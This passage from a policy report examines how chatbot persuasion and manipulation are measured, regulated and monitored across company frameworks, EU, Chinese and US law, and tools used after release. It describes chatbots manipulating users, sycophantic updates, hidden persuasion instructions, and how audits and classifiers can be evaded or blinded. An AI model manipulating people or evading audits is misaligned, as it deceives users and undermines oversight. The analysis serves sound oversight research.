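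A threshold could instead depend on cost, for example whether a chatbot persuades voters more cheaply than advertising does. This is closer to the reason for worrying about mass persuasion, but the result is very sensitive to assumptions. Chen et al. put the cost per persuaded voter at $100 for advertising and $74 for a chatbot. They assumed that a chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in real life and that an advertisement keeps only 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7. Chatbots had therefore already crossed such a threshold in 2025 if the lowest estimate is right, but were far from it if the median is right.

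All of these thresholds treat honest and dishonest persuasion alike. A chatbot that persuaded people with accurate facts about smoking could exceed the limit, while one that lied but failed to persuade anyone would pass. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a benchmark intended to distinguish beneficial from harmful influence. Until there is an accepted way to make that distinction, a developer could set separate limits on how much a model persuades people and how often it lies or manipulates.

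Wherever the threshold is set, the developer has to decide how to handle uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 SD and a trial with 120 people per group measures an effect of 0.36. The margin of error is about 0.25, so the true effect could be as high as 0.61. If a trial with 1,000 people per group gave the same result, the upper limit would be about 0.45. A developer benefits from running small trials if a model passes whenever a trial fails to prove that it is over the threshold. Requiring the whole margin of error to lie below the threshold gives the developer a reason to run large trials instead. Google DeepMind's written policy takes this stricter approach. It applies a safety margin and calls for added safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

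The stricter rule produces more false alarms, and so does testing more widely. Testing three topics in each of three countries takes nine trials. If each trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model will set off at least one 37% of the time. A first alarm should therefore lead to a repeat of the trial or to extra safeguards. It is too weak a basis for blocking a release, especially since nobody has established what size of laboratory effect corresponds to serious harm outside the laboratory.

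### Updates and delay

Google tests a new model at its first release. It tests later versions again only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better on measures such as coding, reasoning and general behaviour. This policy could miss changes in persuasion, though it makes sense for knowledge of weapons. GPT-4o's jump in persuasiveness and its later sycophancy both came with updates that looked ordinary. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate of harmful persuasion attempts rose and fell sharply across a year of Gemini releases, with no overall trend. It would be safer to run the automated tests on every update, including changes to the system prompt, and to repeat the trial with people if the results change.

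A trial of single conversations need not delay a useful product for long, which is the usual objection to testing. Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 people in six days in December 2024. They estimated that each conversation on the survey platform Prolific cost about $2.39, including payment, fees and computing. At that price, two groups of 2,000 people would cost less than $10,000. Longer conversations and trials in several countries would multiply the cost, but a company that serves millions of people could still afford it. Staff time and ethical review would add to the cost and the delay, though a developer can reuse the same design for each model.

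The objection is stronger against slow tests. Developers couldn't repeat an eight-week experiment for every update, and waiting a month to see whether opinions change back would delay a model that may be more accurate than the current one. A developer could run these longer studies on the previous model, or on volunteers during a staged release, and use the single-conversation trial and the automated tests to decide whether to go ahead with the wider release.

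## What do company policies and laws require?

Among the leading developers, Google has gone furthest in measuring persuasion before release, with a written threshold and trials on people. The European Union's AI Act comes closest of any law to requiring such a test. China requires companies to test chatbots for forbidden content before launch, but not for their effect on opinions. American law deals mostly with disclosure and catastrophes.

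### Google's threshold

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced Google's threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people talk to it, and if "additional expected harm at severe scale" could reasonably result. "Additional" means beyond the harm people would do without generative AI. Google's own experts chose to study the contexts in which severe harm seemed most likely.

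Google DeepMind judges whether a model has reached the threshold mainly by how effectively it manipulates people. The company found that Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help someone reach a decision. It promised to keep monitoring this, but saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective. Under this policy, a chatbot could manipulate people more often with each release and stay below the threshold, as long as it got no better at changing their minds.

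Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026 with the same wording, which it still labels "exploratory". The new version also has a lower set of "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not yet severe. These levels cover weapons and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. For manipulation, the only step below severe harm is an alert threshold, which Google uses to tell when a model is getting close.

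If a model reaches the full threshold, Google must add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before a public release. When weighing the remaining risk, Google may consider whether rivals already offer a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for one company, since holding back a persuasive chatbot achieves little if people can use another. But if every developer makes the same argument about the others, none of them will hold back. Google partly concedes this, writing that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

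The published results give outsiders little to check. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) contains one number on manipulation, a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changing beliefs, compared with material that involved no AI. Gemini 3 Pro had the same maximum. If 20 people in 100 change their minds after reading the non-AI material, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplying by 3.6 gives 0.9, or about 47 people in 100. If only 5 in 100 do, the same ratio gives about 16 in 100. Readers need the underlying percentages to know how many people the chatbot persuaded. The card also places the result below the alert threshold without giving that threshold as a number, so nobody outside Google can tell how close the result is to it.

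Google uses outside testers, who sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. Kowal and colleagues later got the same model to comply with nearly all their requests to argue for clearly harmful acts, so the low rate probably depended on what the testers asked. The testers also measured only what the model wrote. Google studied its effect on people in its own trial of 610 participants.

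Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, several times as many as the Gemini 3 Pro report, and includes a section on independent testing. Its chapter on the effectiveness of misuse safeguards has sections on cyber attacks and weapons, but none on manipulation. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the policy still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. This criticism fits the manipulation threshold, because Google picks the contexts, sets the alert level, runs the main trial and interprets the result.

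### OpenAI's missing tiers

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The definition includes influence operations and election interference. This later document explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU.

The document describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks (cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for harmful manipulation. At Tier 2 for weapons, for instance, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In a short paragraph on manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. OpenAI has a general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it treats a model as over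 a threshold when it cannot rule this out. Neither rule does much to limit manipulation, because OpenAI has published no threshold for it.

OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by measures like monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating models beforehand. Monitoring does suit influence operations, because the danger depends on who is using the model and whom they can reach, which laboratory tests can't reveal. But this is a weak reason for having no tiers, because OpenAI both tests for cyber attacks before release and monitors for them afterwards, even though cyber attackers also can't be caught until they use the model.

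Severity no longer explains the difference either. The governance document sets a far lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and its definition of manipulation covers campaigns that undermine democracy.

### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Most developers' safety policies omit persuasion. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 such policies in December 2025, and only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's listed persuasion or manipulation among the threats they covered.

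| Developer | Threats in its policy, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, cyber attacks, AI that does AI research |
| Meta | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyber attacks, advanced autonomy |
| xAI | Malicious use (including weapons), loss of control |

A developer can test for persuasion without having a policy on it, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it tested whether its models could run an influence campaign. But without a threshold set in advance, the developer can decide what a bad result means after seeing it, or stop testing.

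xAI has since added manipulation to its assessments. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) names the danger as a model with superhuman ability to manipulate beliefs, which someone could use for large-scale disinformation. To test for it, xAI ran MakeMeSay, the codeword game that OpenAI had used. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older Grok model, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI reasoned that a model which does badly at such a simple game poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

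That inference fails for xAI's earlier model, Grok 4. It also lost most of its games, in which it had to trick a chatbot into saying a word, yet it persuaded real people about the minimum wage in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

The same document has more informative results on delusions and misuse. xAI found that Grok 4.20 endorsed users' persistent delusions in 2% of simulated scenarios, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1. But when a system prompt encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32% of scenarios, up from 20%, which xAI attributes to the model following system prompts better. This matters for persuasion because business customers write their own system prompts, and people at xAI can use a system prompt to change Grok's politics.

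### The European code on powerful models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers these risks. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

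Signatories must assess every such model for four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It specifically mentions conversations of several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which closely fits a chatbot with hidden instructions.

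The developer must work out how its model could lead to this harm, evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, and compare the results with tiers it set in advance. According to the passage METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer then sends a report to the Commission's AI Office, normally before the model goes on the European market. The code lets developers use different criteria for some other risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four named risks.

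OpenAI's public document therefore appears to fall short of the code that OpenAI signed, because it contains no tier for manipulation. The document is a summary, and the full version that OpenAI gives the Commission may contain one. If so, the summary omits the information that would show what OpenAI regards as too persuasive. Google's policy fits the code better, because it has a level that its models have not reached. Whether "substantially change beliefs" is measurable depends on the alert threshold, which Google has not published.

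Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under this part of the Act. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The public has no such right, and the code requires signatories to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

Using the amount of training computation to decide which models a rule covers makes more sense for weapons than for persuasion. With help in choosing its replies, the small Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. It has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, its training took 7.2 × 10^23 calculations, about a fourteenth of the European reporting threshold.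 Somebody could build a highly persuasive chatbot on such a model without having to report it to the AI Office.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to AI systems of any size, and has done so since February 2025. It bans a system from the market, and also bans its use, if four conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
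2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine, the heaviest in the Act, is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

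To win a resident's support for the tram, the chatbot invents a deadline and falsely claims that everyone on her street will vote yes. This meets the first condition, because the chatbot deceives her. If she votes yes only because of the lies, the second and third conditions are also met. The fourth is doubtful, because she loses only a little money through her property tax and her one vote almost certainly does not decide the result. All four conditions would clearly be met if the chatbot used the same tricks to make her move her pension into a worthless fund.

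The harm test therefore permits a lot of manipulation that wrongs people without injuring them much. It also works badly for political persuasion, because the damage is spread over a whole electorate and no individual suffers enough to complain. The text allows a prosecutor to argue that a group was harmed. But the prosecutor would still need to show that the chatbot impaired people's decisions and that serious harm was likely, which would be hard if its effect were as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured.

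It is also unclear whether Article 5 covers only intentional manipulation. The words "or the effect" suggest that a developer can break the rule by accident, but "purposefully manipulative" suggests otherwise. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it to. On that reading, Article 5 could apply to a chatbot that learned to manipulate users through training on their approval, if the harm was serious enough.

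Article 5 does not require anyone to run a test. A developer may still want to run one to avoid a large fine, or may prefer not to, since a trial showing that its chatbot manipulates people would be useful evidence against it.

### Notices and the 45-million-user trigger

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving companies more time to mark AI-made content in a machine-readable way, but it did not propose delaying the chatbot notice. The duty does not apply when the fact would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, so it changes little for someone who opens ChatGPT. It matters more for someone who receives a campaign's text messages or talks to a salesperson who turns out to be a program. The duty does not require a company to reveal that its chatbot has instructions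 to favour a side.

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot subject to these duties. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The company has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

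The Digital Services Act's duties cover persuasion more directly than the AI Act's ban does, because they apply without proof that anyone was harmed. According to Euronext, OpenAI will have to assess and limit the risks that ChatGPT poses to electoral processes, fundamental rights and users' mental wellbeing, among others. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide turnover. An assessment is due when the duties begin, every year after that, and before a company introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Independent auditors check compliance, the company later publishes its reports, and approved researchers can apply for data.

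Access to data may be the most useful of these. Researchers now rely mostly on Anthropic's figures. They could ask OpenAI for counts of political conversations and use them to estimate how many people receive one-sided answers before an election.

The Act doesn't specify how to assess the risk, so OpenAI could just describe its policies. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect far-reaching effects on the leading developers' products, but think many questions will remain open until the Commission begins supervising. One is whether a new model counts as a new function. If it does, OpenAI will need an assessment before each major release.

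Because the duty depends on the number of users, it also starts only after many people are using a chatbot. ChatGPT's obligations will start more than four years after its launch. Some chatbots may never be covered, however popular they become. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers questions, partly by searching the web, so a companion chatbot that never searches the web might be neither a search engine nor a platform.

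### China's tests before launch

Since 2018, China has required a security assessment of online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". Its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend this requirement to chatbots. A company that offers such a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess it and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators expect companies to do both before launch, and they treat nearly every public chatbot as able to sway opinion.

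The technical guidance that followed in 2024 requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining state power to discrimination. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

No Western rule sets numbers like these, and the limit on needless refusals is a good idea for any test. But the questions test what the chatbot writes, and nobody has to measure whether it changes readers' opinions. A chatbot could pass while being extremely persuasive, as long as it persuaded people of things the state permits. The system therefore does much more to protect the government from chatbots' influence than to protect users from influence by the government.

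A second set of rules comes closer to addressing manipulation in the usual sense. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft prohibited using emotional traps or misleading information to push users into unreasonable decisions. It also barred companies from making psychological control or dependence a design goal, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

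Under the draft, a company needed a security assessment when it launched such a service, and again when it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The monthly figure is far below Europe's 45 million. A low threshold triggers an assessment while few people are using the service, but it burdens small companies. Because the draft also required an assessment at launch, it avoided the main weakness of the European threshold, which applies only after a service has many users.

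### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law that most resembles the European code. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the European figure. These developers must report on each new model when they release it, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk.

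SB 53 does not cover persuasion. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyber attack or serious crime largely by itself, or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that swung an election would not fit any of these categories. Deception by a chatbot can count as a safety incident if it deceives its own developer to defeat the controls on it, but not if it deceives a member of the public.

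New York's RAISE Act, which takes a similar approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It too concerns catastrophes, so it adds little regulation of persuasion.

An older Californian law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to deceive Californians online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence how they vote. Someone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law. The law applies only where there is an intention to mislead, and it doesn't prohibit an openly artificial chatbot from lying about a candidate. It may not cover text messages, because it defines "online" in terms of websites and applications.

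Both states also regulate companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continuing use that the companion is not human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the companion is not human if a reasonable person might be misled into thinking it is, and reminders every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. Both laws require companies to have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People may be easy to influence in this setting, but neither law limits what a companion may try to persuade an adult to believe or buy.

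No federal statute requires developers to measure persuasion. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which would cover a chatbot that lies to sell a product, though probably not one that argues for a candidate. In September 2025, the commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The order treats hidden slant as a defect, but it applies only to government purchases. But in December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and those laws currently do the most to regulate chatbots.

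American legislators also have less freedom to regulate chatbots than European legislators do. The First Amendment protects political speech, so a law that held back a chatbot for being too persuasive would be challenged in court immediately. A law requiring developers to test their chatbots and publish the results would be easier to defend, though a developer might still argue that it compels speech.

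### The rules side by side

| Rule | What triggers a duty | Persuasion test before release? | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | First release of a new frontier model, or a large gain in ability | Yes, with people | Internal reviewers; the public sees a report | None |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Release of a frontier model | None specified | No results specified | None in the document |
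| EU code and AI Act duties on systemic risk | 10^25 training calculations | Yes, by a method the developer chooses | EU AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No | Nobody, unless there is an investigation | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| AI Act, Article 50 | A chatbot that deals with people directly | No | Users see a notice | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
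| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users | A risk assessment, but no set test | Commission and auditors, later the public | 6% of turnover |
| China's generative AI measures | Ability to sway public opinion | No, a test of content | Regulators | Suspension of the service, or fines under other laws |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 training calculations | No | The public and a state agency, for other risks | $1 million per violation |
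| California bot law | Deception about being a bot, to win a sale or a vote | No | Nobody | $2,500 per violation |
| Companion laws | Offering a companion chatbot | No | California's health department receives reports from July 2027 | California: private lawsuits, $1,000 or more per violation; New York: $15,000 a day |

For the European fines, the higher of the two amounts applies.

Only the first and third rows include a requirement to test persuasion before release, and a company can rewrite its own policy at any time. For most developers, the duty to test therefore rests on a single European code. No one has yet seen the code's requirements on manipulation enforced. Developers send their reports under the code to an office in Brussels. A voter in Ohio or an investor in India benefits if a developer changes the model for everyone, but cannot read what the developer found.

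These rules would also work poorly in a case like OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The European code requires a developer to revisit its assessment when it has grounds to think a change has undermined that assessment. The Digital Services Act requires a new assessment before the release of a function likely to have a critical impact. Both requirements depend on the developer expecting trouble, and OpenAI did not expect any from this update.

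## Can monitoring after release detect manipulation?

Rules that rely on a developer's foresight help little when an update goes wrong unexpectedly, so somebody has to monitor chatbots once people are using them. Monitoring is fairly good at catching users who repeatedly break the rules, and it can reveal a change in the chatbot itself if somebody compares the new version with the old one. It is poor at detecting slow harm to one vulnerable person.

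| Method | A user's misuse | A developer's hidden instruction | Drift after an update | Slow harm to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that scan conversations | Good | Only if the developer looks for it | Fair, if alarms become more frequent | Poor |
| Summaries of overall use | Fair, for new patterns | Only if the developer looks for it | Good | None |
| Investigations of linked accounts | Good | None | None | None |
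| Outside audits with fixed questions | None | Good, with the right questions | Good | Poor |
| Comparison of groups using different versions | None | Good, if someone independent runs it | Good | Only as an average |

These ratings are judgements based on how each method works.

### Scanning conversations

A classifier is a program that scores each conversation for how likely it is to break a rule. The developer trains it on examples that people have labelled, chooses the score at which it flags a conversation, and runs it on conversations as they happen. Anthropic uses classifiers to enforce its election rules, which forbid deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, and misleading information about how to vote.

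Breaches are rare, which makes them hard to monitor. In its September sample of 250,000 American conversations, Anthropic found that about 0.002% broke its election rules, or 20 in a million. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. The 0.1% figure may be optimistic for anything as hard to define as manipulation.

| Stage | Real breaches | Innocent conversations |
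|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20 | 999,980 |
| The classifier flags | 18 | About 1,000 |
| A second check keeps | 17 | 20 |

Fewer than 2% of the classifier's alarms are correct. A developer that suspended accounts based on them would punish about 55 innocent people for every guilty one.

A second stage of review solves most of this problem. A slower, more expensive model reads each flagged conversation in full, which is affordable because there are only about 1,000 of them. If it keeps 95% of the real breaches and 2% of the false alarms, as assumed in the table, a person has 37 conversations left to read, nearly half of them real breaches. The second stage also spares about 980 innocent people from having a stranger read their political conversations. But the developer misses one more breach, for a total of three out of 20. The second stage may also make the same mistakes as the first,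 which would make it less useful. For example, both could easily flag a speech that a novelist wrote for a fictional propagandist.

Anthropic's 0.002% is a rough figure because it amounts to about five conversations. Even if the analysis classified every conversation correctly, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 47 in a million. The count also leaves out any breach the analysis missed.

Developers can do better by counting alarms per account. If false alarms occurred independently, an innocent user with 65 conversations would have about one chance in 23,000 of setting off three or more. A user who broke the rules in every conversation would set off nearly 60. In practice, false alarms are not independent, because a campaign volunteer who writes leaflets all day may trigger the same mistake repeatedly. But three alarms are still a much better reason to investigate than one.

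### Summaries of overall use

A classifier finds only what its developer thought to look for. To learn what else people are doing, a developer can summarise conversations in bulk without having staff read them. Anthropic produced its September figures with a tool called Anthropic Insights. It had described the general method in 2024, for an earlier tool called Clio:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details.
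2. A program groups similar descriptions together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few people, because a small group could identify someone.

An analyst might then see that questions about voter registration doubled in a week, without seeing who asked them. Such summaries are well suited to detecting changes in a chatbot's behavior after an update, since the developer can compare groups of conversations from before and after. If the chatbot starts endorsing users' grand theories about physics much more often, the developer can look into why.

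The fourth step protects privacy by discarding groups below a minimum size, so it may miss a handful of operators planning a campaign or a few people with an unusual delusion. The method also depends on a language model's descriptions. If that model shares the chatbot's political slant, it may describe a one-sided answer as balanced.

### Following the accounts

People who run covert campaigns usually need several accounts and have to do a good deal outside the chatbot. Investigators start from one suspicious account, look for others with similar wording, timing or purpose, and trace what the operators publish elsewhere.

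OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed expert community in Israel. The community's website published copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences. A classifier reading one conversation at a time could not have uncovered the whole campaign, because a request to write a post about sovereignty is harmless by itself.

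OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local recruits, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A search for AI-written text would have missed that material. OpenAI could connect it to the operation because the people in charge used ChatGPT.

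People running a manipulation campaign can make it harder to detect by using somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They were stealing data, but a propagandist could use the same method to pass for a legitimate business customer.

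### What monitoring found in the midterms

Developers reported little misuse in the 2026 midterms. More people used Claude during that election than during any earlier American one, and Anthropic concluded in December that misuse had remained rare. OpenAI set up a "war room" to watch its products during the campaign. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, says it was meant to prevent models from acting in a rogue way and users from violating OpenAI's terms.

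The clearest case of foreign interference in American politics that year came well before the vote. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI had banned for covertly posting about American technology policy. One group produced comments and images claiming that new data centres were raising families' electricity bills.

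These findings are reassuring about large-scale misuse, but misuse in a small share of conversations could still have a large effect. One conversation can produce hundreds of posts, and a skilled operator tries to make each request look ordinary. The developers were mainly looking for users who broke rules, so their counts would miss a voter who asks an honest question and gets a wrong deadline or a slanted summary. To find those failures, developers would need to examine the chatbot's answers.

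### Asking a chatbot the same questions

Outside researchers can audit a chatbot by posing as ordinary users, asking it a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers. They ask each question several times because the answers vary, and they repeat the audit every week or month. A lasting change in the scores suggests that the developer has altered something.

Velez and colleagues argue that audits are well suited to catching hidden instructions. A chatbot can influence people only through what it tells them, so covert persuasion has to leave traces in its answers. A company that wants a larger effect must have the chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, which makes the traces easier to find.

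Their eight-week experiment shows why an auditor has an advantage over a user. The chatbot raised universal basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, so the average user in the stealth group saw it come up two or three times, too rarely to notice a pattern. An auditor who held 1,000 similar conversations before the change and 1,000 after it would have found the subject in about 34 of the second set, compared with perhaps one or two of the first.

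An audit that measured only the average slant of the chatbot's answers could still have missed the manipulation. The chatbot opposed each person's existing view, so half of the test accounts might have received arguments for basic income and the other half arguments against it, which would have put the average close to zero. Counting how often the chatbot mentioned basic income would have exposed the instruction. An auditor who doesn't know the subject in advance can have a program compare how often every subject comes up, but with hundreds of comparisons, some subjects will come up more or less often by chance.

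Developers can help by publishing their tests. Anthropic has released the questions and scoring method it uses to check whether Claude treats opposing political views equally. A model does badly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%. Outsiders can rerun the test after every update. It would catch openly unequal treatment, but probably not a stray sentence about basic income in an answer about a household budget.

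Audits of factual answers are more advanced. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Kevin Greene at Princeton, who checked what chatbots and Google's AI summaries said about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Most of the answers were accurate about 92–95% of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so an audit in English alone would have overstated the accuracy of the answers Spanish-speaking voters received. Audits also go out of date quickly. Bode and Groome also describe a study by Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, which tested how six chatbots handled election conspiracy theories and found their rejection of the theories promising. One of the six was GPT-4o, which was several generations old by the time of the election.

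A developer that wanted to deceive auditors could try to recognise them. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A new account that asks 500 questions about politics is easy to spot. Auditors can make themselves harder to spot by using old accounts, varying the wording and mixing in questions on other topics, such as recipes.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

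Even an honest chatbot may answer an auditor differently from a regular user, because it remembers earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project, measured this difference in the last four days before the midterms. In the study, 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being shown which answers were personalised.

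Asking each question twice in each condition matters because answers differ even when the condition is the same. The gap in slant between a personalised and an unpersonalised answer was 0.12 SD (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the gap between two unpersonalised answers. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote gave outright advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

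This is early evidence for the mirroring that Rafael Batista worried about, though the researchers warn that their numbers may change. The slant is small, and the 0.10 SD figure measures differences between answers, not a shift in opinion. The result matters more for audit design. Answers moved left for Democrats and right for Republicans, so averaging over both could make the chatbot look balanced. An audit that used fresh accounts would detect no personalisation. Recruiting real users solves both problems, but it is slower and requires people to give researchers access to their accounts.

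### Comparing groups of users

Developers routinely give a new version of a chatbot to a random sample of users before everyone else gets it. Because the sample is random, a later difference between those users and the rest is evidence that the new version caused it. When an audit finds that a chatbot's answers have changed, this comparison can show whether the change affects people.

Velez and colleagues' experiment was a comparison of this kind. In the weekly surveys, the estimated effects on opinion ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, about the size of their standard errors (the typical error due to chance), so a developer relying on those surveys would have had no reason for concern in any week. Even in the final survey, the estimated effect of 0.034 SD was less than twice its standard error of 0.018. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could survey 100 times as many people, which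 would cut the standard error to 0.0018 and make the same effect easy to distinguish from chance.

Users' impressions gave a clearer signal than their opinions did. Their sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose by 2.8 standard errors, while their opinions shifted by 1.9. Companies are more likely to track trust and message counts, which barely differed. They could therefore improve monitoring with little effort by adding one survey question about whether the chatbot seems to be pushing a view.

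Comparing groups of users is a poor way to detect rare, severe harm. If one user in 10,000 develops a serious delusion during a trial with the current version, and a new version doubles that rate, a developer with 100,000 people in each group would expect 10 cases with the current version and 20 with the new one. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would still produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The developer would also have to find the cases, and few users would report them in a survey.

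### What monitors cannot see

Slow harm is hard to detect because it may not show in any single conversation. A man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him might mention it on Monday, ask about hidden microphones on Thursday, and draft a resignation letter the following week. Each conversation could look like ordinary work stress. To notice the pattern, the developer would have to link his conversations and draw conclusions about his mental state. That might help him, but he did not ask for it, and a false alarm could confirm his fear that somebody is watching.

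Monitoring for political manipulation also conflicts with privacy. A developer that checks whether its chatbot is steering voters has to sort conversations by political content, and could end up with a record of users' opinions that a government or a thief might want. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping only totals and deleting the rest quickly, but investigators then have less evidence when they discover an influence operation months later.

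An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers need not share any conversations with its developer, so the developer cannot scan them or ban the operator. If the operator posts the model's output on a social network, the network may still notice accounts that behave alike. If the operator runs a private chatbot for voters or customers, outsiders can audit it only if they know it exists. Stricter monitoring by large developers may therefore push the most determined operators towards open-weight models, which would make those developers' own figures look better.

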